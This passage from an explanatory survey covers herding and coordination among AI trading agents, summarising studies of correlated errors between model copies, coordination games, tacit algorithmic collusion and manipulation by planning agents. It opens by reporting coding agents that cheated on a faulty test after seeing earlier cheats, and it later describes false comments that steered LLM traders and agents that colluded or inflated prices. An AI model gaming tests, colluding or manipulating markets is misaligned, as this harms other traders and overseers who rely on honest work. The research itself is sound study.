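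That 68 percent is still very high, so learning what is acceptable cannot be the whole explanation. Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the code, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still went on to cheat.

These agents may have cheated because they learned from the record how to pass a test that every honest program failed. Vaid found a smaller effect of this kind among agents that worked alone. Of the 60 agents that saw a working cheat with no author's name, 12 cheated, compared with 4 of the 60 that saw no cheat. Telling agents that the cheat came from a teammate whose work the system had accepted did not increase the number. Every agent that cheated in this experiment wrote its own code for the cheat.

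The experiments provide little support for a reputational explanation. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. Most of the effect therefore did not require a teammate. In another experiment, the record included a note from an honest agent saying that it had stopped because of the faulty test. If agents had been cheating for fear of standing out, this example should have reduced cheating substantially, but 78 of 84 still cheated, compared with 81 without the note. This evidence is limited because the record also contained an accepted cheat, and agents may have paid little attention to the note. A warning in the team chat worked much better where the record had no labels, reducing cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents.

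The weak effect of rejection does not rule out a reputational motive either. In most of the experiments, the system labeled work automatically and also rejected honest programs, because they failed the faulty test. An agent that saw a rejected cheat could expect rejection whether it cheated or not. The second manager in Scharfstein and Stein's model prefers failing alongside the first to failing alone, and an agent with the same preference might still copy the cheat.

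Vaid varied who judged the work. In one experiment an AI reviewer judged it, and in another some agents read that a project lead had accepted the cheat. But no experiment tested whether agents behave differently when the judge ranks them against one another. To test for an effect of reputation, a researcher could keep the same record and acceptance rule, and tell only some of the agents that the operator would rank them against their teammates and replace those that stood out.

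## Agents that share weights or training data

Economists developed theories of herding for people, who think separately and come to act alike because they read the same news, watch each other or worry about the same clients. Copies of one model are alike from the start because they share weights, even if none sees another's trades. Models that share only training data may also be somewhat alike.

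*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which a group of agents can fail together. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models have the same weaknesses, so one input can cause them all to fail. In conformity bias, agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. Cutting off contact between agents would prevent conformity bias but not monoculture collapse.

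### Why copies upset the usual calculations

If twenty copies of one model all buy the airline's shares and p is 0.5, H is at its maximum of 0.41, even if the copies had no contact with each other.

Copies with the same news feed would also routinely produce high values of H. Suppose headlines favor buying for half of all stocks and selling for the other half, and each copy makes the favored trade 98 percent of the time, like the toy agent at a temperature of 0.5. The average H is then 0.39, compared with the 0.027 that Lakonishok and colleagues found among pension fund managers. At a temperature of 1, it is still 0.29. An investigator should expect values this high from the copies on an ordinary day, though they would be very unusual among human traders and would call for an explanation.

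Traders who learn from others' choices also learn less when those others are copies of one another. In the earlier cascade example, where signals are right 70 percent of the time and the price is fixed at 50, a third trader with a bad signal buys after two purchases because she counts two good signals against her own. If the first two buyers are copies that judged the same evidence in the same way, their purchases reflect only one good signal. The third agent's bad signal cancels it, so the agent values the share at exactly 50 and has no reason to buy or sell.

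If the third agent does not know that the first two are copies, it will buy, and a cascade will start from a single judgment, which is wrong 30 percent of the time. If every later agent also treats the first two as independent, the line will end up on the wrong side 30 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent when all the signals are independent.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

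Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, since chance and different inputs make them disagree some of the time. The effective number of agents, which came up earlier in connection with shared documents, puts a figure on this. If N agents make errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

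For n independent agents it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

n equals the number of agents when ρ is zero, but if ρ is above zero, n cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many agents join the group.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for small language models. The agents traded in a prediction market, where shares pay out if an answer is correct, so the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. They chose between a right and a wrong answer to each of 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each agent started with $100 and bet when its confidence in an answer was higher than the probability implied by the market price.

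Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the right answer 67.6 percent of the time as a market. A single copy working alone was right 70.2 percent of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. A majority of ten independent agents, each as accurate as the single copy, would have been right about 90 percent of the time, counting a tie as half. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better than the market of ten.

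The agents in these markets could see the price, so they might have become more alike by following each other. Begin and colleagues also ran four different models outside the market, where no agent could see the others' actions. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for a Mistral model. For two different models, the average was 0.40. Llama's copies reached 0.70 in the market, compared with 0.59 outside it, so most of their similarity did not depend on seeing the price.

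Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 1.4 independent agents. At a correlation of 0.40 the equivalent rises to 2.2, but that figure applies only if all ten run on different models. A firm that used five copies each of two models with these correlations would get the equivalent of about 1.75 independent agents.

In the cascade example, a third agent with a bad signal should value the share at 54 if the first two buyers are copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.68, at 59 if the correlation is 0.40, and at 70 if the errors are independent. It would still buy in each case, but its expected profit after two copies is only 4, so a small trading cost or a slightly better signal of its own would stop the cascade.

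Both correlations may be lower for other kinds of questions. Models that learned from similar text could all have absorbed the same misconceptions, as Begin and colleagues acknowledge, and TruthfulQA would elicit them. The effective number also measures only how much information a group has. Twenty copies with as much information as 1.4 agents still place twenty orders, and those orders move the price as much as anyone else's.

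### What preference training does

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference training, which they argue pushes models towards the same preferred answers. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions by showing it examples of good answers. Many then use preference training, in which each example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Begin and colleagues studied a version called direct preference optimization, in which the developer adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

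To test this, they compared models from just before and just after this stage. They used the Tülu 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI and a pair of models from researchers at Princeton.

| Model | Correlation between copies, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion weights | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion weights | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
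| Princeton, 8 billion weights | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model performed close to chance before preference training, which probably partly explains its low starting correlation. The Tülu results are more convincing and are good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model agree more.

When two copies of a model answer separately, they have the same chance of getting a given question wrong, so the correlation between their errors depends only on how consistently the model answers. If a model always gets the same 70 of 100 questions right and the other 30 wrong, the correlation is 1. If it has a 70 percent chance of being right on every question, it is equally accurate, but the correlation is zero. Preference training seems to move models from the second case towards the first, much as lowering the temperature does. A higher correlation between copies after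 preference training is therefore not evidence that the training makes different models agree more.

This still matters for twenty copies that trade the same shares. But the before-and-after comparisons here are all between copies, so they don't show that preference training brings different developers' models closer together. To show that, a researcher would have to measure the correlation between two such models before and after that training.

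### Do better models trade more alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied similarity between different models in a trading task. They divide each agent's action into two parts:

action = λ × (true value − price) + r

The first part is corrective, because it pushes the price towards the share's true value. If the share is worth 120 and costs 100, the gap is 20, and λ measures how strongly the agent responds to that gap. The remainder, r, covers everything else that affects the trade, such as recent price trends or analysts' opinions.

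If the remainders are independent, they cancel out in a large group. If they have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

which is the formula behind the effective number, written as a sum. Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second, ρσ², stays the same however large the group becomes. Ross and colleagues call it a floor on risk.

Seven language models each responded to 64 trading scenarios that varied in the price gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model answered every scenario five times, and its answers were averaged. The analysis then subtracted each model's estimated response to the price gap and measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

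Pairs with a higher average capability had more similar remainders, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. Capability and shared provider together explained 58 percent of the variation between pairs with MMLU-Pro and 47.5 percent with the Arena scores, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. The floor was 0.010, about half the 0.021 variance of a single model, so even a very large group of such models would count as only about 2.1 independent ones.

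### What 21 pairs can support

The 21 pairs contain much less information than 21 separate observations would, because each model appears in six of them. One weak model that behaves oddly lowers six correlations at once. Ross and colleagues report p-values of 0.001 or less, but as a rough guide, a fit this close across seven separate observations would have a p-value of about 0.09 with the Arena scores and 0.05 with MMLU-Pro. The evidence for a link with capability is therefore suggestive, and establishing the link would take more models.

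The evidence on providers is weaker still. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and used seven of them in this test, so at most three of the 21 pairs of models came from the same company. That is too few to detect anything but a very large effect, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the provider is unimportant. Ross and colleagues nevertheless conclude that using models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures.

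Their two measures of capability also disagree about some models. GPT-5.4-nano has the third-highest Arena score of the eight but the second-lowest MMLU-Pro score.

Noise could produce part of the pattern. If weaker models answer more erratically, an average of five answers will still contain much chance variation, which lowers their correlation with every other model. Stronger models would then seem more alike only because their answers are more consistent, as with preference training and copies. Correlating each model's answers with its own answers to the same scenarios on another run would help test this.

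The remainders are not necessarily errors, either. The calculation removed only the response to the price gap, so two models that both buy more after an analyst's favorable report will have correlated remainders. This is unintentional herding on a shared signal, and it may be sensible.

Larger studies support the link between capability and agreement. Ross and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 models and found about 60 percent agreement on incorrect answers. But Ross and colleagues attribute this agreement to shared architectures, which suggests that a model's origins matter as well as its ability.

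### When similar agents help a market and when they harm it

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for one share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each market, the agents all ran on the same model and traded alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The agents saw an imprecise estimate of the true value.

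The price stayed closer to the true value as agents replaced more of the noise traders. In markets with no noise traders, the average distance between the price and the true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively on the price gap, even though it had the lowest benchmark scores of the three. The agents in each market were copies of the same model, so an investigator would have found them clustering heavily, but in this case the clustering corrected the price.

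In the last experiment, every agent received eight comments in each round claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were agents, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of noise traders alone. With neutral comments, all of the agents' trades pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, 68 percent of Gemini's trades did so, compared with 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's.

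The damage came from false information that all the agents received. A mix of models would have received it too, so diversity might not have helped much. In Kohli's simulation, by contrast, false information reached only one provider's agents, and that provider's market share mattered.

The experiment is less useful as evidence that more capable models are riskier. The most capable model did trade in the wrong direction most often, but the experiment included only three models. The false comments also contained instructions, and a model that is better at following instructions may have done worse for that reason.

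### Three companies' models that recommended the same trades

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations from Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. The models answered separately. On 189 occasions, all three made the same buy or sell recommendation for a stock on the same day. The shared recommendation was to buy in 97.0 percent of cases when the market had been rising and in 95.6 percent when it had fallen.

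The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time. Three independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right 64.9 percent of the time.

These figures overstate how similar the models' reasoning is. Two models that always recommend buying will be right or wrong together, so their errors have a correlation of 1 whatever information they have. Zhang also left out recommendations to hold. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5 percent of its calls, compared with 8.5 percent for Gemini and 1.8 percent for Claude. Most of DeepSeek's sell recommendations are not among the 189 cases because at least one of the other models made no call. After a market fall, 98 percent of Claude's calls were still to buy, while DeepSeek's share fell to 68 percent.

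The three models clearly shared a tendency to recommend buying. The LSV measure would miss this tendency almost completely, because p would be about 0.97 and nearly every stock would have the expected share of buyers.

### Markets of one model and markets of several

Simulated markets allow a direct comparison between copies of one model and a mixture of models. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a classic experiment in which people tend to produce bubbles. Traders exchange shares for 30 rounds, and the dividends, the interest on cash and a final payout are set so that a share is always worth 14. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 24 agents, four on each of six models. The table shows the average squared distance between the price and 14.

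| Traders | Squared distance from true value |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 |
| All six models together | 5.9 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 |
| People | 429.8 |

Mixing the models did not make the market reliably safer. The mixed markets did better than the average single-model market but worse than four of the six, and one of the three mixed markets had a noticeable bubble. All six models are old, and newer ones would probably value the share correctly. Still, ten copies of a good model may do better than ten different models if several of those are bad.

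In a market where all the traders are copies of the same model, herding would not show up in the trades, since every purchase needs a seller, but a shared mistake would affect the price. The copies of GPT-3.5 pushed the price steadily upward, while those of Gemini kept it well below 14 before it recovered. Changing the underlying model also changed how the market behaved in a simulation called StockAgent, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*.

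### Thousands of traders on one model

The largest record of copies of one model trading with real money comes from cryptocurrency. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day contest in February and March 2026 in which 3,505 accounts traded twelve memecoins, tokens with little purpose beyond speculation. Each account had its own agent, and all the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B. Customers provided the money, wrote instructions and used sliders to adjust settings such as risk and trade size.

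Within one hour on March 1, 45 percent of the active accounts (1,544 of 3,454) bought the same token. At the peak they made 441 purchases a minute. This is strong evidence of herding in the broad sense, but the cause is uncertain. The agents had the same weights and similar market data, either of which could explain it, and they may also have reacted to the price rise that the first buyers caused. Barton and colleagues call the agents' behavior "strongly social", but the buying spree alone does not show that any agent followed another.

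The other figures from Barton and colleagues are harder to interpret. They counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. The contest produced about 300,000 transactions, an average of roughly 100 every ten minutes, so ten accounts could often sell a popular token at about the same time by chance. They also found that 92.9 percent of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling. If this figure covers all tokens together, it would be compatible with very strong herding. With 50 trades in each period, almost every period would include both buying and selling even if 90 percent of traders were buying.

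The average overlap between two accounts' portfolios rose from 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 means both hold the same tokens. But the contest periodically eliminated the weakest token. With fewer tokens to choose from, portfolios would overlap more even if agents picked at random.

Because every account used the same model, the record cannot show how much of the clustering came from the weights. It does show that agents with identical weights can act differently, since more than half of the active accounts did not join the buying on March 1.

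### What prompts, memory, tools and temperature change

Instructions can make copies of a model act in opposite ways. In some of their markets, Begin and colleagues told some agents to work out the right answer and bet against it. These agents' errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of the honest agents, although all of them ran on the same weights. Giving each of ten honest agents a different role, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

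In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) found that agents keep to the strategy in their prompt even when it loses money. When prices rise, an agent prompted to act as a momentum trader buys, and one prompted to act as a contrarian sells. Lopez-Lira warns that trading could become correlated if many agents with similar models follow similar prompts.

However, the same prompt does not make different models act alike. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, six models each received the same prompts and $10,000 to trade with for about two weeks. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini often bet on falling prices, while Claude Sonnet rarely did. Each model had only one account, so some of this difference could be chance, but it fits Claude's tendency not to recommend selling in Zhang's data.

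Copies of the same model build up different histories when each keeps its own memory. In the experiment by Henning and colleagues, each agent wrote notes for itself after every round and read them in the next. Twenty copies started with the same cash, shares and instructions but ended with portfolios of different value. Small random differences in the first orders probably grew as each copy built on its own notes and holdings. Copies that read from one shared set of notes would have less opportunity to diverge.

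Tools can have the opposite effect, because they affect what an agent notices. Barton and colleagues also ran a service on which several hundred agents, nearly all running on one model in the later months, traded about 100 contracts, mostly with pretend money. The agents saw a short list that included the three contracts that had risen most. The third-ranked contract was 1.75 times as likely to attract a trade as the fourth-ranked, which was in a similar market position but not on the list. Almost half of all new positions were in listed contracts, compared with the 9 percent expected from random choice. An investigator who saw the agents trading the same three contracts could blame the model or suspect an agreement, even though the main cause was the length of the list. Song similarly found that agents trade more alike when they retrieve the same documents.

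Raising the temperature makes copies less alike, at a price. Begin and colleagues tried four settings with Llama:

| Temperature | Error correlation | Ten copies count as | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 71.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 69.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 69.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 61.9% |

Raising the temperature to 1 made the copies somewhat more independent with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5, they were much more independent, but largely because they made more random mistakes. Even at a temperature of 1, ten copies were worth less than ten agents on different models.

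### Which agents belong in one class

Economists usually group human institutions by type of business. AI agents could be grouped by their weights, developer, capability or role, and the choice of grouping can determine whether an analyst finds herding.

Suppose ten copies of a model trade as momentum traders and ten more as contrarians. The airline's shares rise, so the first ten buy and the other ten sell. If an analyst puts all twenty in one class because they share weights, H is −0.088 and there seems to be no herding. If the analyst groups them by role instead, all ten agents in each class make the same trade and H is 0.38 for both classes.

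Shared weights are the best place to start, because the difference between copies of one model and other pairs is the clearest result in this literature. Some pairs fall in between, since developers often build new models by training an existing one further. For example, the Princeton models that Begin and colleagues tested started as Meta's Llama 3. Models related in this way may be more alike than models trained separately.

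An agent's developer is easier to identify than its exact model, but there is little evidence that knowing the developer is a good substitute for knowing the model. Ross and colleagues had too few pairs to settle the question, and the three models that Zhang studied shared a strong preference for buying although they came from three different companies. A supervisor who treated each company's agents as a separate class could mistake that shared preference for an agreement between the companies.

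Capability may help predict how similar two models are. Zhang notes that Kim and colleagues found the highest error correlations among larger and more accurate models, even across providers. But capability is a matter of degree, with no natural boundaries between classes, and the same model can rank near the top on one benchmark and near the bottom on another.

Of the four, role is closest to what economists mean by a class and is the easiest for an operator to change. It includes much of what makes agents trade alike, such as their instructions, risk limits and tools.

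The comparison group for judging whether agents are coordinating should be as specific as the records allow. If twenty agents share a model, a role and a news feed, they should be compared with how often agents with all three in common would make the same trade without any contact. The rate for AI agents in general would be lower, so using it would make independent trades look suspicious.

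## Deliberate coordination and how it differs from herding

In a game that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960, two people who cannot talk to each other each choose heads or tails, and both win a prize if their choices match. If they chose at random, they would match half the time. They usually do better because most people choose heads and expect others to do the same, just as the two friends in Paris both go to the Eiffel Tower.

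Another agent's sale matters to an agent that herds for information only because of what the sale reveals. The heads-or-tails players can't learn anything about the coin from each other, and each player's choice matters to the other only because they have to match to win.

### Naming the same city

Ballestero and colleagues designed an experiment that separates this kind of coordination from the similarity that agents show anyway. They put twelve open questions to 301 people in the United States and 16 language models from seven developers. For example, they asked for any city in the world, any color or any positive number.

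The experiment had three versions, called treatments. In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do. In the coordination treatment, the instructions promised a reward only if another subject gave the same answer, and in the divergence treatment, only if the other subject gave a different one. Human subjects could earn a dollar this way, while the models received only the instructions. The researchers asked each model every question 50 times per treatment, with no memory shared between answers.

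They measured the agreement rate, which is the probability that two independent answers are the same. For a model that names Tokyo 60 percent of the time and Paris 40 percent, the rate is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. The table shows the averages.

| Who answers | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

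The picking column measures primary monoculture, since nobody there has a reason to match. Strategic monoculture is the change from that column to the other two. Copies of a model match far more often than people do when matching is rewarded, but most of that agreement is already present in the picking column.

This makes a match between copies weak evidence that they are coordinating. Two copies are only about 1.2 times as likely to give the same answer when matching is rewarded as when it isn't (72/58), whereas two people are 2.2 times as likely. The true figure for copies may be somewhat higher, because only the coordination prompt included an instruction to think thoroughly. Adding that instruction to the picking prompt in a rerun with 14 of the models lowered agreement between copies from 57 to 45 percent, which would make the ratio about 1.6.

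The models' answers are better evidence of strategic monoculture than the agreement rates. When any positive number would do, the models' most common answer was 7, and they chose 1 only 6 percent of the time. When they had to match, they chose 1 in 79 percent of cases. Similarly, the share that chose "e", the most common letter in English, rose from 8 to 50 percent. The models switched to answers that stand out for a reason another model could also work out. If they had only become more consistent, they would have given their usual answers more often.

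Not every model followed the incentives. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed less often when the instructions rewarded matching (79 percent) than when they didn't (89 percent). Copies of Google's Gemma 3 agreed 92 or 93 percent of the time in all three treatments, even when the instructions rewarded them for differing.

### Why copies find it hard to differ

In theory, differing is easier than matching. With n possible answers, an agent that chooses at random differs from its partner with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the partner does. With a hundred cities, two random choosers would differ 99 percent of the time. But two copies that always give the same response to a prompt will match every time, which is ideal in the coordination treatment and the worst possible result in the divergence treatment.

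The models often looked for an unusual answer and arrived at the same one. Asked for a geometric shape that another model would not choose, they said "pentagon" 20 percent of the time, although it was not among their five most common answers in the picking treatment. They could usually list close to a hundred valid answers when a question had that many, so they did not lack alternatives. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model write such a list and then choose from it at random, copies of a model agreed only 12 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the same models in the divergence treatment.

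Making agents less alike helps them differ but makes it harder for them to match. Pairing different models had both effects, as did raising the temperature to the maximum for copies of the same model. Lowering it to the minimum had the opposite effects. Even at these extremes, the models were better than people at matching and worse at differing. Giving the models personas based on the human participants brought their answers closer to people's but did not change this. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy improved its results by only about two percentage points in either task.

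The models' written reasoning changed more than their answers. Ballestero and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning without telling it which treatment each text came from. The share of texts with reasoning about what another player would choose, or about which answer stands out, was 68 percentage points higher in the coordination treatment than in the picking treatment, while agreement between copies was 14 points higher. In the divergence treatment, reasoning about obscure answers increased by 68 points and agreement fell by 31.

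Stated reasoning can therefore show a response to incentives that is mostly not visible in the choices, because copies that already agree have little room to agree more. But it does not prove what caused an answer. The prompts in the two strategic treatments mentioned another model and a reward, so a model that only restated its task might have sounded strategic. Several models also provided only summaries of their reasoning.

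All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be getting better at differing. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason step by step before answering, agreed 11 and 12 percent of the time in the divergence treatment, compared with 39 percent for the older GPT-4o.

### Thirty investors and the exit

Naming cities has no consequences for anyone else. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied a coordination problem that can bring down a fund. In their simulation, 30 of a fund's 50 investors are AI agents that can redeem their shares now for 1 or stay until the fund's investments pay off. The other 20 always stay. An agent that stays receives

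2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures how well the investments will do and W is the number of investors who redeem. The fraction shrinks as W grows, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave.

If θ is 0.6 and nobody redeems, staying pays 1.20, so an agent should stay. If the other 29 agents redeem, staying pays only 0.79, so the agent should redeem too. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 staying is best. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the other agents do.

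Thirty simultaneous redemptions could therefore have either of two causes. If θ is 0.45, each agent would redeem even if it were the only one deciding, so the cluster is unintentional herding on a shared signal. If θ is 0.53, each agent redeems only because the others might.

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The simpler kind uses Q-learning, a form of trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and then moves the estimate for the action it took towards the payoff it received. After 500,000 rounds of training, all the Q-learners redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. When only one Q-learner was deciding, it switched at about 0.5, so the presence of others made the Q-learners redeem at higher values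 of θ. An investor would switch at 0.56 if it expected every other agent to redeem or stay with equal probability.

The other agents were 30 separate runs of one language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, with identical prompts and a temperature of zero. They all redeemed when θ was low and all stayed when it was high, but they split at values in between. At a θ of 0.55, some reasoned that the other agents would see the benefit of staying, and stayed. Others redeemed after expecting a rush to redeem, preparing for the worst case or assuming that the other agents were equally likely to stay or redeem.

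DeepSeek-R1 matched itself 75 percent of the time in the coordination treatment of the city experiment, so it can coordinate when one answer stands out. Anand and colleagues explain that in the fund, nothing in the prompt made one belief about the other agents more natural than another. Agents running on the same model can therefore fail to act together even when they would benefit from doing so.

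The language models coordinated better when each had different information. In another version, they received separate, imprecise estimates of θ instead of its true value. They mostly redeemed when their estimate was below the cutoff that game theory predicts, about 0.57 with these numbers. An agent with a low estimate could infer that the fund was probably weak and that the others had probably received low estimates too, which helped it predict what they would do. In Song's simulation, agents acted less alike when they had fewer documents in common. Different information can have the opposite effect when agents' payoffs depend on one another, as they do in the fund.

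The Q-learners also clustered in ways that no theory of sensible coordination would predict. In one version, θ was the probability that staying paid off, and those who stayed got nothing if the fund defaulted. This change left the average payoff and the language models' behavior the same, but the Q-learners redeemed far more, even where staying was best whatever the others did. After a few defaults, a Q-learner's estimate of the payoff from staying could fall so low that it rarely stayed again and had little chance to correct the estimate. Agents that share this learning bias will redeem together even when the fund is healthy.

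### Profiting by holding back

Coordinating agents can also make money by trading less. Suppose two agents learn that a share priced at 100 is worth 112, and every share that either of them buys raises the price for both by 1. If each buys four shares, the price is 108 and each makes 16. Neither could do better by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. If each buys three, the price is 106 and each makes 18. But either agent could then make 20.25 at the other's expense by raising its own order to 4.5 shares.

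Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a more realistic market with the same temptation. Several Q-learners know what an asset is worth and trade on that knowledge over many rounds. The other participants are noise traders, a market maker, and investors who ignore news about the asset's value. The Q-learners cannot communicate, and the only inputs to their tables are the latest values and prices. In many market conditions, they still learned to hold back and made more than the competitive profit.

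They did this in one of two ways, depending on the market. In markets with little noise trading and many investors who ignore news, they learned a price-trigger strategy. Each agent places small orders as long as the price stays near the level that small orders would produce. If the price moves too far, the agents start trading aggressively and everyone's profits fall. In the two-agent example, an agent gains 2.25 once by cheating, but each round of competition afterwards reduces its profit by 2, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. The strategy works only when there is little noise, because otherwise the agents can't tell whether the price moved because someone cheated or because of a random trade.

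In noisier markets, the agents kept their orders small because of a learning bias like the one that made the Q-learners leave the fund. Profits vary more on large orders. If a random trade pushes the price up by 2, an agent that buys four shares loses 8 and one that buys three loses 6. After a run of bad luck, the agent stops placing large orders, so its estimate of what they earn stays too low. Good luck has no lasting effect because the agent keeps placing large orders and its estimate comes back down. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". They had expected the price-trigger strategy, but according to Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, the result in noisy markets surprised them.

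More noise weakens collusion that depends on price triggers but strengthens the learning bias. Accordingly, a chart of the agents' profits in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) shows collusion when noise is low and when it is high, but not in the middle. With price triggers, the extra profit comes mainly from investors who ignore news, while with the learning bias it comes mainly from noise traders.

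Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was none. The objection is persuasive for noisy markets, where each agent holds back because it underestimates what large orders earn, not because of what it expects the others to do. Other traders lose money as they would to a cartel, but the agents are not coordinating. The objection is less persuasive for price triggers, where each agent's restraint is profitable only because the others will punish a deviation, which is how cartels keep their members in line with or without an agreement.

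The LSV measure doesn't detect holding back, because it counts traders rather than shares. Two agents that know a share is worth more than its price will both buy it, whether they compete or collude. The signs of collusion are smaller orders and a price that stays further from the true value, at 106 instead of 108 in the example. Dou and colleagues also found that it became harder to trade without moving the price.

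All the agents in these simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this helped both kinds of collusion but was not necessary for either. They compare firms that use one provider's model to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. They also argue that traders would not want to upgrade to a better algorithm, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would disappear. But the first trader to upgrade would still gain for a while, so traders would be tempted to upgrade just as they are tempted to break the collusion itself.

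How far the results apply to real markets is uncertain. Goldstein considers them credible because algorithms, unlike people, have no awareness of being in a laboratory. But whether they apply also depends on whether the simulated market resembles a real one, where traders come and go and use many different methods. Researchers can't yet settle the question with market data because, as he notes, they do not know which traders use which algorithms.

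### Speculators that plan ahead

The Q-learners that held back only reacted to past results. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their agents the ability to anticipate how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market. The simulated market now includes feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When there is enough feedback trading, the planning agents learn to buy aggressively together after good news, which draws in the feedback traders and pushes the price above the asset's true value. The agents then sell together and profit at the feedback traders' expense. They can also do this in reverse, with a falling price.

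This is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is far too high, every agent has a reason to sell before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish an agent that deviated. According to Dou, the agents overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating.

In this case, coordination does produce clusters. The planning agents would buy together while the price rose and sell together while it fell, and the LSV measure could be high in both periods. But reputational herding among fund managers can also push a price too high before it falls back, and so can momentum traders with no plan. A cluster of purchases followed by a cluster of sales is therefore consistent with manipulation but not enough to identify it.

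### Coordination that produces different actions

An observer who treats clustering as the sign of coordination will sometimes conclude that agents are coordinating when they are only similar, like the copies that named the same city when they had no reason to match. The observer will also miss agents that coordinate by doing different things.

Suppose the two agents from the earlier example receive news about eight stocks, all priced at 100. Four are worth 112 and four are worth 88. Each share the agents sell lowers that stock's price by 1, so selling the overpriced stocks earns as much as buying the underpriced ones. The agents could compete in all eight stocks, hold back in all eight, or divide the market so that each trades two underpriced stocks and two overpriced ones.

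| What the agents do | Order size | Profit per agent | H in every stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete in all eight stocks | 4 shares | 128 | 0.25 |
| Hold back in all eight stocks | 3 shares | 144 | 0.25 |
| Trade four stocks each | 6 shares | 144 | 0 |

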